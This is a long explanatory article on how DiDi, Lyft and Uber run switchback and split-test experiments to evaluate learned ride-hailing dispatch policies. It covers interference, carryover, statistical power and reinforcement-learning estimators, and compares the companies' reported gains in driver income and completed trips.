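Suppose there are 120 free drivers and 200 requests, and each driver can take only one. The company assigns 100 requests at random to its old policy and the other 100 to a new one. Either policy would serve 120 requests if it handled all 200. If the new policy differs only in claiming drivers first, for instance by sending its offers a moment earlier, it might serve 80 of its 100 requests and leave 40 drivers for the old policy.

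| | Served by old policy | Served by new policy | Total served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy for everyone | 120 of 200 | – | 120 |
| Split test | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 120 |
| New policy for everyone | – | 120 of 200 | 120 |

The new policy appears to double the number of riders served, but the true gain is zero. Statisticians call this interference, which occurs when one group's treatment changes the other group's outcome.

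Interference can also hide a real improvement. Lyft's new dispatcher was meant to spread drivers better across each city. As Azagirre and colleagues point out, this would have helped riders in both groups, so a split test could have shown little difference between them.

Splitting the drivers instead doesn't solve the problem, because drivers under the new policy can take orders from the others. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (Weintraub, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) discusses the bias that arises when a platform randomises either side of a market. A company could split both riders and drivers and forbid matches between the groups, but each group would have half as many free drivers. If pickup times halve when the number of idle drivers quadruples, as in the earlier wild goose chase example, halving the number makes pickups about 41% longer. The test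 would measure both policies in a much thinner market than the one they are meant for.

### Switching the whole market

Companies therefore usually run a switchback experiment, in which a whole city alternates between the two policies, and compare blocks of time instead of groups of people. Everyone in the city has the same policy at any given moment, so the two policies never compete for a driver.

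Qin and colleagues describe DiDi's design, which divides the day into three-hour blocks and alternates between policies A and B. With eight blocks a day, a fixed rotation would give policy A the same hours every day, perhaps including the morning rush. DiDi avoids this by reversing the order on alternate days and usually running the test for an even number of days. Over two weeks, each policy gets every block of every weekday once, because the two Mondays, for example, are seven days apart and so have opposite orders.

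Lyft's design adds randomness. In the simplified version that Azagirre and colleagues present, blocks last one hour and are grouped into consecutive pairs. For each pair in each region, Lyft randomly picks which policy runs in the first hour and uses the other in the second. In the second week, every hour gets the policy it didn't have in the first. Random assignment makes the blocks less likely to line up with another regular pattern, such as another team's experiment. The team discards data from just before and just after each switch, when the effects of the two policies may mix.

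The length of the blocks varies widely between the tests that companies have described.

| Test | Block length | Blocks per week in one market |
|---|---|---|
| DiDi's module for delaying matches, Brazil | 30 minutes | 336 |
| GenMatch | 1 hour | 168 |
| DoorDash's store agents | 2 hours | 84 |
| DiDi's value-based dispatchers | 3 hours | 56 |
| Lyft's reinforcement learning dispatcher | More than 4 hours | Fewer than 42 |

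Uber also tests its dispatcher with switchbacks. Its *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* mentions a series of global tests with randomised timing but doesn't give the length of the blocks.

### Carryover from one block to the next

Each block starts with the cars wherever the previous policy left them, and any effect this has on the new block is called carryover.

Suppose a city's drivers normally earn \$10,000 in total every half hour. A new policy doesn't change earnings in the half hour it runs, but it leaves cars in better places, which raises earnings to \$10,100 in the next half hour. If the company ran it all day, earnings would rise by 1%.

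Now suppose the company alternates between the policies every half hour. Drivers earn \$10,000 in each new-policy block because it follows an old-policy block, and \$10,100 in each old-policy block because it follows a new-policy block. The test therefore shows a 1% loss, even though the new policy produces a 1% gain.

With three-hour blocks, only the first half hour of each block is affected. Drivers average \$10,083 per half hour under the new policy and \$10,017 under the old one, so the measured gain is about 0.67%. If the company also discards the data from the first half hour of each block, it measures the full 1% gain.

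In Lyft's test, most measures took two to three hours to settle after the new dispatcher was switched on. The dispatcher might learn quickly that cars were scarce in the city centre, but it couldn't move any there until riders ordered trips in that direction. To measure the settled market, the team needed time blocks of more than four hours, which is unusually long for Lyft.

DiDi used shorter blocks, of half an hour, in Brazil. Liu and colleagues used them to test EXHOLD, the module that delays unpromising matches, in five cities for 21 days from 21 December 2025. *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026), which compares a later version of the module with EXHOLD, used half-hour blocks in five Brazilian cities for 28 days in May and June 2026. Delaying a match for a few seconds may have shorter-lived effects than changing where the dispatcher sends cars, but some trips that start in one half hour end in the next,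 so some effects probably carry over between blocks.

A test can get the direction of an effect wrong. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (Xiong, Chin and Taylor, 2024) used past experiments on a ride-sharing platform to estimate curves showing how effects changed the longer a treatment ran. In 68% of the curves, the effect changed sign. For example, a new surge-pricing algorithm might put riders off immediately but later shorten waits by attracting more drivers.

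### The cost of longer blocks

Longer blocks reduce statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real effect, because a week holds 168 one-hour blocks but only 42 four-hour blocks.

Suppose average earnings vary between blocks with a standard deviation of 5%, whatever the block length, for reasons unrelated to dispatch. After a week, the standard error of the difference between the policies is about 0.77 percentage points with one-hour blocks and 1.54 points with four-hour blocks. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1%, the company would need nearly five weeks of one-hour blocks or nearly 19 weeks of four-hour blocks in a single market. Lyft could spread its test over all its regions, but using longer blocks still increased the time it needed.

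This example somewhat overstates the problem, because a four-hour average usually varies less than a one-hour average. But discarding data makes the problem worse. A company that dropped the first three hours of each four-hour block would have only 42 usable hours in a 168-hour week.

The effects are also small. Wen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments*, write that ride-hailing tests seldom last more than two weeks and usually look for effects of 0.5% to 2%.

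Frequent switching also exposes both policies to similar conditions. Rain at 6:00 pm probably means rain at 6:30 too, so if the policy changes in between, the weather affects both policies about equally. If the policy changes only at midnight, one policy gets the whole rainy evening. *Dynamic Causal Effects Evaluation in A/B Testing with a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much this changes the variance of the estimate in a simple case with no carryover. If the random errors in neighbouring half hours have a correlation of 0.5, switching daily gives about nine times the variance of switching every half hour, or three times the standard error.

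Wen and colleagues found mostly positive correlations of this kind in two datasets from a ride-sharing company. They conclude that frequent switching works better when carryover is weak, and longer blocks or whole days work better when it is strong. A company therefore has to know something about carryover before it can choose a good experimental design.

### How long should a block be?

Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, derive the design with the smallest error in the worst case. They assume only that future policies can't affect present outcomes, that carryover ends after a known number of periods, and that outcomes stay within fixed limits.

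The recommended design is to toss a fair coin to choose the policy for each block. Most blocks should last as long as the carryover, and the first and last should be twice as long. If carryover lasts two hours and the experiment lasts twelve, the company tosses the coin at the start of hours 1, 5, 7 and 9. Data from the second halves of the first and last blocks always count, because the effects of earlier policies have worn off by then. Data from the middle blocks and the first half of the last block count only if the previous block had the same policy, which happens half the time.

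The estimate divides each usable outcome by the probability of getting that run of policies. Suppose there are four periods, carryover lasts for one, and the company chooses the policy for each period by coin toss. Any two neighbouring periods have a one-in-four chance of both getting the new policy, and the same chance of both getting the old one, so each usable outcome is multiplied by four. If the sequence is new, new, old, old, only the second and fourth periods are usable. If 72% of orders are matched in the second period and 69% in the fourth, the estimated gain is $(4 \times 72 - 4 \times 69)/3 = 4$ percentage points.

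The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over all possible coin tosses, but a single result can be absurd. If all four tosses chose the new policy and 72% of orders were matched each time, the same formula would give a gain of 288 points. Longer experiments reduce this noise, but Wen and colleagues found in simulations that this kind of simple weighting had much larger errors than methods that model the market.

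DiDi's regular alternation wouldn't suit this estimator if carryover outlasted a block. The same policy runs in two successive blocks only around midnight, when the order reverses, so the company would have very little uncontaminated data.

Xiong and colleagues chose a design by testing candidate schedules on historical data, with effects drawn from earlier experiments. The best candidate used blocks of random length that averaged twice the platform's usual length. It cut the mean squared error by 33%, which reduces the typical size of an error by about 18%. Balancing the policies across times of day and days of the week helped most, followed by choosing a good average block length. The exact switching times mattered less.

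### Estimating the effect with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can help evaluate a dispatcher as well as train one. Shi and colleagues treat the old and new policies as two actions and the condition of the market as the state. They then apply temporal-difference learning to data gathered under both policies to estimate the discounted rewards each would produce if the company used only that policy from then on.

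In the earlier example, the method could learn that new-policy blocks leave cars in better places and that better-placed cars earn more. Combining the two facts reveals the 1% gain, even though the old policy's blocks have higher earnings. The method requires the Markov assumption that the recorded state contains everything about the past that matters for the next step. If the company recorded only the number of drivers and not their locations, the method might miss the effect altogether.

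Shi and colleagues applied their method to a live test in one city. The new policy could offer an order to a driver who had nearly finished another trip, while the old one considered only free drivers. The company alternated between the two policies every half hour from 3 to 16 December. The state consisted of the number of requests, the time drivers spent online, and a measure of how well supply met demand.

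An ordinary comparison of average income gave a p-value of 0.18, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The new method found a significant increase in driver income by the end of the twelfth day. The team checked the results after the first week and then daily, using thresholds designed to limit the extra false alarms that repeated checks cause. When they applied the same test to two weeks in which the two policies were identical, they found no significant difference.

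This is better evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't prove that the estimate was correct, because nobody knows the true effect in the live test. The method also gives later income less weight. With the team's discount factor of 0.6, income two hours later counts for only 13% as much as immediate income.

### Correcting a split test afterwards

Farias, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Markovian Interference in Experiments*, keep the simple random split and change the calculation. An ordinary test compares the immediate rewards under the two policies. Their Differences-in-Q's estimator compares Q-values, which also include the effects of each decision on later rewards:

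$$\widehat{\text{gain}} = \frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{new}} \hat Q_k}{n_{\text{new}}} - \frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{old}} \hat Q_k}{n_{\text{old}}}.$$

The first sum covers every decision $k$ made by the new policy, and the second covers those made by the old policy. $n_{\text{new}}$ and $n_{\text{old}}$ are the numbers of decisions each policy made. $\hat Q_k$ is the estimated total reward from decision $k$ onwards, relative to the experiment's average, given the state of the market and the policy used for that decision. This estimate assumes that the random mixture of both policies continues after decision $k$, so it can be learned from the experiment's data.

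A market with one car illustrates the correction. In each five-minute step, a request arrives with probability two thirds. If the car is free when a request arrives, the old policy completes a match 45% of the time and the new one 55%. Once the car has a rider, the trip ends in each step with probability one third. Over 1,000 steps, the car would make about 158 trips under the old policy and 175 under the new one, a true gain of 17.

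In a split test with half the requests under each policy, the car is busy half the time. An ordinary comparison gives a gain of 33 trips per 1,000 steps, twice the true gain, because it leaves out the requests the car misses while it is busy. On average, the car misses half a later trip for each extra trip it takes. The Q-values include this loss, so the estimate corrected with them is 17 trips per 1,000 steps. If the car were busy 80% of the time, the ordinary estimate would be about five times the true gain.

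The correction isn't exact, but its bias shrinks with the square of the difference between the policies, which suits dispatch because most changes are small. The theory assumes that the influence of the market's past fades quickly and that the Q-values are accurate, though accurate Q-values are hard to get for a whole city.

Farias and colleagues tested the method in a simulator of Manhattan with about 300,000 requests and 7,000 drivers a day. They changed how readily the dispatcher sent an empty car instead of one that already had riders. The true effects of three such changes were +0.5%, −0.9% and −4.6%. Their estimator was the only one to get the sign right all three times. The other methods, including one that randomised both riders and drivers, did no better than the ordinary comparison.

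Another approach corrects ordinary split tests by subtracting from each match the value of the driver it uses. *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (Bright, Delarue and Lobel, 2022) measures that value with a shadow price, which is how much the total would rise if one more driver were available. In the example with 120 drivers, one more driver would serve one more request, so each driver has a shadow price of one ride. The new policy's 80 rides used 80 drivers and the old policy's 40 used 40, so both contribute zero after the subtraction and the false gain disappears. Bright works at Lyft, which has a practical interest in making ordinary tests usable.

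### Getting more from a short test

Recent work tries to increase statistical power without making tests longer, for example by coordinating the blocks across several markets. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) combines balanced assignment across many units with protection against carryover. If half of a company's cities run each policy at any moment, a national holiday affects both policies at once. However, the paper was mainly motivated by experiments on individual products, and cities differ in size far more than two similar products might.

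Other methods change the schedule. *Designing Time Series Experiments in A/B Testing with Transformer Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, to choose the sequence of policies. *Robust Sequential Experimental Design for A/B Testing* (2026) accounts for the number of orders and the time drivers spend online. In 400 runs of a simulation built from a ride-sharing company's data, its design beat every other design tested. *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) works on the analysis instead, using ideas from the problem of choosing repeatedly between two slot machines.

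Researchers have also extended the methods for testing significance and correcting interference. A randomisation test reshuffles the schedule of policies many times to see how often chance would produce a difference as large as the observed one. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) evaluates such tests in a simulator with 300 cars and 300,000 requests, using between 30 and 300 blocks. In one comparison, both policies use the same pricing rule, so any detected effect is a false alarm. *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026) adapts Differences-in-Q's to queues, with versions based on queue length and response time.

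Researchers can check these methods in simulation, where the true effect is known, but a design tuned to simulated carryover may do worse in a city where carryover lasts longer.

### Judging a policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. It would let a company reject bad dispatchers without trying them on riders or drivers. The usual method gives more weight to recorded decisions that the new policy would make more often than the old one did.

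Suppose that in one situation the old policy sends Driver A 90% of the time and Driver B 10% of the time, while the new policy always sends B. In 1,000 records, about 100 show what happened with B, and each of them counts ten times. If 80% of B's trips go ahead, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the old policy sent B only 1% of the time, there would be about ten useful records and the standard error would be about 13 points. If it never sent B, there would be no data on B.

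Most dispatchers are close to this last case. A solver given the same orders, drivers and match weights normally returns the same assignment every time, so that assignment has a probability of 1 and every other has a probability of 0. For pairs the solver never chooses, the weighting formula divides by zero. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with GenMatch, and trained its acceptance and cancellation predictions only on pairs that DiDi had offered.

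The records contain similar situations with different matches, because drivers and riders move around. A model can use these to fill the gaps, but the result depends on the model. Uber checks its value function by comparing its predictions with what drivers in the same area and time slot later earned. This is a good way to find errors in the values, but those drivers worked under the existing dispatcher, so the check can't show what they would earn under a different one.

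A company could add a little randomness to choices between nearly equal matches, record the probabilities, and use them to estimate how a new policy would perform. This helps with single decisions but much less with long sequences. If the old policy picks between two options with equal probability and the new policy always picks the first, only one in 1,024 ten-decision sequences will match the new policy on average, and each match gets a weight of 1,024. More advanced methods avoid multiplying weights, but Farias and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimator can still have a variance that grows exponentially with the number of market states. Their method allows a small bias to avoid this growth.

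A switchback has a milder form of the same problem. The company wants to know what would happen if one policy ran all the time, but its data come from a market that keeps switching between two.

### Comparing cities

A company can also give different cities different policies for weeks or months. Each city keeps the same policy throughout the test, so no effects carry over from one policy to another, and slow changes have time to appear. Interference between the cities is small if few drivers work in more than one of them.

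Comparing cities is imprecise because there are few of them and they differ. Suppose monthly growth in trips varies between similar cities with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With ten cities on each policy, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, too large to detect a 1% gain reliably. Matching cities by past trends, as DiDi did after its 2021 launch, reduces this noise, but a local shock after the launch could still distort the comparison.

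sysdesign-wiki's *Lyft — Beyond A/B Testing* (2026) summarises how Lyft combines regional splits with surrogates, which are early measures that predict a later outcome. Lyft uses them for questions such as how a week of higher driver incentives affects rides over the following weeks. A surrogate might be the number of hours that drivers work in the first month. It gives the right answer only if it captures the ways in which the policy affects the later outcome. A dispatcher that increased drivers' early hours but annoyed them with long pickups could make them more likely to quit, and the surrogate would miss it.

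### What short switchbacks can't see

In a switchback, the same drivers and riders experience both policies. If a better dispatcher attracts new drivers, they will also work during the old policy's blocks, so the comparison between blocks will miss much of their effect, even if the experiment runs for longer.

Drivers' working hours are a particularly important case. In *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) found that when Uber raised fares, drivers at first earned more per hour and began to work more. Riders also ordered fewer trips, so drivers spent a smaller share of their time with passengers. Within about two months, hourly earnings had returned to roughly their old level. An earlier version, *Labor Market Equilibration: Evidence from Uber*, suggests that earnings fall back because drivers can choose their hours and new drivers can join easily.

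A better dispatcher could have a similar effect. If it raises hourly earnings from \$25 to \$25.50 and drivers respond by working 2% more hours without serving more riders, their hourly earnings fall back to \$25. Unlike a fare increase, better service may attract more riders, so some of the gain could last, but a switchback with blocks of a few hours can't measure how much.

Rider loyalty is just as hard to measure. Someone who waits 20 minutes on Friday evening may use another app the following week. Those lost trips are equally likely to fall in either policy's blocks, whichever policy caused the long wait. *Balancing Network Effects, Learning Effects, and Power in Experiments* (Feng and Bauman, 2022) describes a similar conflict at DoorDash, where experiments have to limit interference, give couriers time to adapt to a change, and still have enough power to detect an effect.

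A company also learns little about rare events from a short test. New Year's Eve comes once a year, and in each city only one policy can be running at midnight. Serious incidents are too rare to compare even in a large test. The *ALIGN-HOLD* experiment covered about 100,000 requests a day for 28 days, or about 1.4 million under each policy. Suppose one kind of incident happens once in every million requests under the old policy, and a new policy doubles the rate. A test of that size would average 1.4 incidents under the old policy and 2.8 under the new one. In about one such test in three, the new policy would have as many incidents as the old one or fewer.

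## What did DiDi, Lyft and Uber gain?

DiDi, Lyft and Uber have all used learned driver values in live dispatch and published the results. Most of the measured gains in driver income or completed trips are between 0.5% and 2%. The companies differ mainly in how they store the values and how often they update them.

### DiDi's table and CVNet

DiDi's table of values replaced batch matching based on pickup distance alone, and engineers could refresh it every few days or weeks. After tests in pilot cities, DiDi put the table into regular service in more than 20 major Chinese cities. Qin and colleagues describe the tests as successful but don't say how much the table improved results.

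CVNet, the neural network that followed, was tested live in several more cities in a simplified version called CVNet Basic. Compared with the production system, this version raised total driver income, the share of orders answered and the share completed by 0.5% to 2%. In three of these cities, driver income rose by 0.73%, 0.93% and 1.65%. The largest gain was in the city with the least training data, which had about a sixth as many recorded driver movements as the city with the most.

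Qin and colleagues suggest that the improvements could add hundreds of thousands of orders a day across China. DiDi handled more than 10 billion rides a year at the time, or about 27 million a day, so a 1% increase would be about 270,000 a day. This estimate assumes that the rest of the market would gain as much as the test cities. DiDi's 2022 dispatcher raised driver income by 1.3% on average but reduced it in one of the smaller cities.

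### Lyft: values that change with every match

Lyft started its project in early 2020, when the pandemic drove away riders and then many drivers. Over the next two years, the two groups returned at different speeds in different places. Azagirre and colleagues wanted a dispatcher that could cope with sudden changes and a long driver shortage, so they designed it to update its values continuously.

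Like DiDi's V1D3, the system learns from both matched and idle drivers after each round of matching. It treats an idle driver as having made a four-second trip that paid nothing, which slightly lowers its estimate of the value of the driver's location.

Lyft calculates a driver's value as a weighted sum:

$$V(s) \approx \sum_{k \in K(s)} w_s(k)\, v(k).$$

Here $K(s)$ is the set of factors that apply to a driver in state $s$, such as nearby map squares, the time of day, the type of vehicle and combinations of these. The system learns a number $v(k)$ for each factor, while engineers fix the weights $w_s(k)$ in advance. For map squares, the weight is inversely proportional to the driver's distance from the square's centre.

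Suppose a driver is 100 metres from the centre of a square with a value of \$40 and 300 metres from the centre of one with a value of \$20. If only these two squares count and their weights add up to 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the driver's value is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20 = \$35. The estimate for a place with few trips can therefore use data from neighbouring squares.

The team considered a deep neural network, which could represent more complicated patterns, but decided it wasn't transparent enough for such a critical real-time system. With a weighted sum, an engineer who sees a strange value can check which factor produced it.

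The match weights also account for cancellations, because a driver whose rider cancels doesn't reach the destination. If a trip leads to a place worth \$30 more than the driver's current location but has a 20% chance of cancellation, the move adds only \$24 to the match weight.

In Lyft's data from Miami, the values at the start of the week of New Year's Eve were similar to those of the week before. They rose on New Year's Eve, when demand rose and drivers became scarce, and returned to the previous week's pattern a few days later. This shows that the values respond to a shortage, but not that the resulting matches were better.

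Early versions did worse, including one that failed to account for some of the market's complications and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases. *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a "Win-Win-Win"* (Kellogg Insight, 2023), based on an interview with Lyft co-author Sébastien Martin, reports that the team spent more than a year revising the algorithm before a version beat the old dispatcher on every important measure.

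In 2021, Lyft ran a month-long switchback experiment in all its regions, with separate tests for busy markets and for smaller, sparser ones. The new dispatcher did better in both. The share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of completed rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the added revenue at more than \$30 million a year. The company launched the system in all its markets in late 2021.

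Azagirre and colleagues write that drivers had more opportunities to earn, but don't report a percentage change in driver income. Martin told Kellogg Insight that the number of people using Lyft hadn't grown and that the improvement came from keeping drivers busier. He also said that if the pricing team runs an experiment while the dispatcher is changing its own behaviour, it becomes harder to tell what caused the result.

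### Uber: a deep network retrained every week

Uber instead uses a more complicated model and updates it less often. In a post dated 2 July 2025, Uber describes a deep neural network that estimates a driver's value from the time, the location and other information. The company retrains the network weekly on completed trips and periods without a passenger. The matching algorithm uses the estimates to help rank possible matches, and gives them less weight when they become less accurate.

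Uber's team alternates between learning values and dispatching with them, as DiDi did. It decided against learning a policy directly because mistakes in live dispatch affect real people and a simulator accurate enough to train a policy proved hard to build.

DiDi adds up a driver's earnings to the end of the day, while Uber adds them up with no end point. The discount factor keeps Uber's total finite. If a driver earned \$5 every ten minutes forever and the discount factor was 0.9 per ten minutes, the value would be 5 / (1 − 0.9) = \$50.

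Uber also highlights that it includes idle time in training, as an event with zero reward. Suppose one suburb leads straight to a \$20 trip and another leads to the same trip after an hour's wait. A network that learned only from completed trips might value the two suburbs equally. When the wait is included, the second fare arrives six time steps later and, with the same discount factor, is worth only about \$10.60. The network can then learn to avoid sending drivers to places where they are likely to get stuck.

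The training also makes the network represent nearby places similarly and distant places differently. This helps it give sensible values to streets where few drivers have been, much as CVNet's overlapping maps do for DiDi.

In a series of switchback tests around the world, driver earnings rose by 0.52% and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%. Uber has since deployed the method in more than 400 cities and says it knows of no larger deployment of reinforcement learning for ride-hailing matching. In its post, Uber doesn't say how long the tests lasted, how many cities took part or how uncertain the two results are.

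Uber also uses the values to match and reposition driverless cars. This seems a natural use, since there is no driver who might ignore advice about where to wait. But Uber gives no results for these cars, so it isn't clear how much the values help.

Uber is now exploring real-time updates, which Lyft already has, and is reconsidering learning a policy directly. Nobody has published a live test comparing Lyft's simple, fast-changing values with Uber's more complicated, slower-changing ones in the same market, so it is unclear which approach works better.

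### DiDi's newer gains in Brazil

DiDi's recent deployments in Brazil use learning to help decide when to match drivers with orders. A module called EXHOLD delays unpromising driver-order pairs. It is a contextual bandit, a simpler kind of reinforcement learning that chooses an action based on the current situation and learns from the reward for that one choice. EXHOLD sorts pairs into levels, and a separate calculation sets how long to hold each level.

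EXHOLD's reward gives a point for a completed trip and subtracts points for cancellations, more when the rider cancels than when the driver does. It also favours holds that prevent bad matches without delaying good ones, and a small term makes the module more cautious when waits are already long.

In the live test, Liu and colleagues found that EXHOLD raised the trip completion rate by 0.49% and driver income by 0.50% compared with DiDi's previous prediction models and hand-written rules. Rider cancellations fell by about 2%, both before and after a driver accepted the trip.

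The team also tested weaker versions on live traffic. Removing the two extra parts of the reward lowered the completion rate by 1.76% and driver income by 1.85% relative to the old rules. The design of the reward therefore determined whether the system produced a small gain or a loss more than three times that size.

*ALIGN-HOLD*, the successor, learns its reward by comparing past driver-order pairs. It compares different attempts to match the same order, orders offered to the same driver, and alternatives available in the market at about the same time. It then trains the holding policy to prefer the kinds of pairs that led to better outcomes.

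In its own live test, *ALIGN-HOLD* raised the completion rate by a further 0.57% and driver income by 0.64% compared with EXHOLD. It held almost exactly the same share of pairs, so the gains seem to come from better choices about which pairs to hold. A version that learned only from comparisons within the same order gained less than half as much in completed trips. Another version, which kept cases where the outcome was weak evidence of match quality, reduced driver income by 0.37%. The full system now handles DiDi's live traffic in Brazil.

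If the gains of the two modules combined fully, they would raise the completion rate by about 1.1% over the rules that DiDi used in 2025. But the tests ran in different months, and no test has compared *ALIGN-HOLD* directly with those rules.

### Comparing the figures

Each system competed against a different dispatcher, and the companies didn't all report the same measures.

| System | Compared with | Test | Driver income | Service |
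|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiDi's CVNet Basic | Production dispatcher | Three Chinese cities | +0.7% to +1.7% | Orders completed +0.5% to +1.2% |
| DiDi's 2022 dispatcher | Standard dispatcher | Five cities, two weeks | +1.3% | Orders completed +0.4% |
| Lyft | Previous batch matcher | All regions, one month | No percentage given | Requests without a driver −13%, rider cancellations −3% |
| Uber | Existing matching algorithm | Global series, length not given | +0.52% | Rider cancellations −2.2% |
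| DiDi's EXHOLD | Models and hand-written rules | Five Brazilian cities, 21 days | +0.50% | Trips completed +0.49% |
| DiDi's *ALIGN-HOLD* | EXHOLD | Five Brazilian cities, 28 days | +0.64% | Trips completed +0.57% |

The table can't show which company has the best dispatcher, because a company with a weak old system has more room to improve. One that has spent years tuning its dispatcher may struggle to gain another half a percent. Azagirre and colleagues say that years of refinement had made Lyft's matcher very hard to beat.

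The income figures also measure different things. DiDi reports the total income of all drivers, which can rise because each driver earns more per hour or because drivers work longer. Uber doesn't say whether its figure is a total or an hourly rate. Lyft's \$30 million is company revenue, so it doesn't show how much drivers gained.

Better matching also seems to help more when drivers are scarce. In the ALIGN-HOLD test, the completion rate rose by 0.78% in peak hours and 0.43% at other times. In the EXHOLD test, it rose by 0.62% and 0.31%. Lyft ran its experiment in 2021, when drivers were still in short supply in many places, so Lyft might gain less in a market with plenty of free cars.

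Baselines also improve over time. In the GenMatch replays by Liu and colleagues, DiDi's 2022 dispatcher completed 0.5% to 0.7% fewer orders than the company's current pipeline. Simulated differences this small are weak evidence, but they show why a 1.3% gain over the 2021 dispatcher can't be read as a gain over today's. The comparison also suggests that the 2022 system is no longer standard in those cities. DiDi may have withdrawn it, or it may have absorbed parts of it into the current pipeline, since the data GenMatch uses still include an estimate of each match's future value.

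The largest live income gain at DiDi, 2.99%, came from GenMatch, which uses supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. The live test compared GenMatch with the production pipeline, not with a dispatcher based on learned values, so it doesn't show that supervised learning is better in general. But it suggests that predicting which matches will fall through can raise income at least as much as predicting where a driver will earn more later.

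### Why a 13% fall can mean a 1% gain

Lyft's 13% is a fall in the number of requests that found no driver. Such requests may have been rare to begin with, so the gain may be smaller than it looks next to the other companies' figures. If Lyft couldn't find a driver for 5% of requests, a 13% fall would reduce that share to 4.35%, and only 0.65 more requests in every hundred would find a driver.

The effect on completed trips depends on how common each kind of failure is. Let $u$ be the share of requests that find no driver, and $c$ the share that riders cancel. If these are the only failures and they don't overlap, Lyft's two improvements raise the number of completed trips by

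$$\frac{0.13\,u + 0.03\,c}{1 - u - c}.$$

The numerator is the share of requests that the new dispatcher completes but the old one didn't, and the denominator is the share that the old one completed. Lyft hasn't published either failure rate, so the following table assumes that riders cancel 10% of requests.

| Requests without a driver, before | Requests without a driver, after | Increase in completed trips |
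|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.87% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 2.61% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 4.35% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 8.70% | 2.0% |

Lyft's other figures also suggest a gain of roughly this size. Lyft provides hundreds of millions of trips a year across all its services and estimates that the new dispatcher adds millions more. For example, three million extra rides on top of 300 million trips would be a 1% increase.

Drivers' income need not rise by the same percentage as trips. It rises by less if the requests that would otherwise have gone unserved are mostly short, cheap rides, and by more if they are long airport runs.

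Uber's 2.2% fall in rider cancellations would explain its whole 0.52% rise in earnings if riders had previously cancelled about 19% of requests, assuming that cancellations were the only failures and that every request saved from cancellation became a trip with an average fare. If riders had cancelled fewer, some of the gain must have come from elsewhere, such as drivers spending less time waiting between trips.

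### How far to trust the companies' results

No outside team has repeated these tests. Doing so would require control of a live dispatcher and access to private trip data, so researchers mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

DiDi's 2022 experiment covered about 12 million requests, and Lyft's covered every region it served, but random variation can still matter in tests this large because the effects are small. The p-values in the *ALIGN-HOLD* paper imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.3% to 0.9% for the gain in the completion rate and 0.2% to 1.1% for the gain in driver income. Both intervals exclude zero, but the true income gain could be a third of the reported one. The intervals also assume that the company's analysis correctly handles carryover and similarities between neighbouring time blocks.

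A large sample can't correct for selective reporting. Lyft's team tested many versions and kept revising until one did well on every measure. If the published results come from the test in which that version first won, they are probably somewhat too high, as the best score among many simulated settings would be. Companies also have less reason to write papers about projects they abandon, so the published gains probably overstate what a typical attempt achieves.

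The studies aren't entirely independent. Zhiwei Qin, the first author of DiDi's account, also co-wrote Lyft's. Soheil Sadeghi, who wrote Uber's post with two others, appears to be the first author of DiDi's 2022 paper, which the post cites. Kellogg Insight, which reports that Lyft's drivers earned more, is published by the business school where Martin teaches. The shared expertise helps explain why the systems are so similar, and it makes the three companies' reported gains weaker evidence than the same result from three unrelated teams would be.

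Still, the method has improved on different baselines, in different countries and with different software. DiDi has also published unfavourable results, including the losses in smaller cities and the failed versions of its holding modules, which makes its positive results more believable. The decisions to deploy the systems widely are weaker evidence because, although Lyft and Uber would probably have noticed a large fall in completed trips, a company could use a dispatcher for years without knowing whether it still adds half a percent.

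## What goes wrong in operation, and what contains it?

DiDi, Lyft and Uber have described some failures of their own dispatch systems, most of which occurred in early versions, weakened test versions or simulations. Other failures are plausible given how the systems learn.

### Values that go out of date

A learned value summarises what drivers earned in the past, so it becomes inaccurate when the market changes. Suppose a business district normally has a value of \$60 and a nearby suburb \$40. On a public holiday the offices close, and a driver in the district can expect to earn only \$20. A \$15 trip from the suburb to the district still gets a weight of 15 + 60 − 40 = 35, which makes it look like an excellent match. With the correct value, the weight would be 15 + 20 − 40 = −5.

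The pandemic, which led Lyft to choose continuous updating, was a much longer disturbance of the same kind. Azagirre and colleagues mention that stimulus payments, new variants and jumps in fuel prices disrupted the market again during the recovery, so values learned in one phase could easily be wrong in the next. But Lyft hadn't yet deployed its learned dispatcher, so the pandemic isn't a documented case of such a system failing.

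Continuous updating corrects errors faster in districts with more trips. In the holiday example, the district's value is \$40 too high. If each new observation points to the correct value and the learning rate is 0.1, the error falls to about \$14 after ten updates and below \$4 after 22. A busy district could produce that many updates within minutes, while a quiet suburb might take all day. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay but make the values jump after a few unusual trips.

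Engineers can inspect a weekly retrained model before releasing it, but a model that updates continuously can learn from a faulty data feed while it is dispatching cars. Continuous updating also reacts to a change only after it has begun, so it can't help the first drivers sent to the empty business district.

### Preparing for bad conditions in advance

Another approach is to plan for conditions that may never occur. *Swedish researchers develop optimisation method for driverless electric taxi fleets* (Renewable Energy Magazine, October 2026) describes Sten Elling Tingstad Jacobsen's doctoral research on this problem at Chalmers University of Technology. The research combines predictions of travel demand with optimisation.

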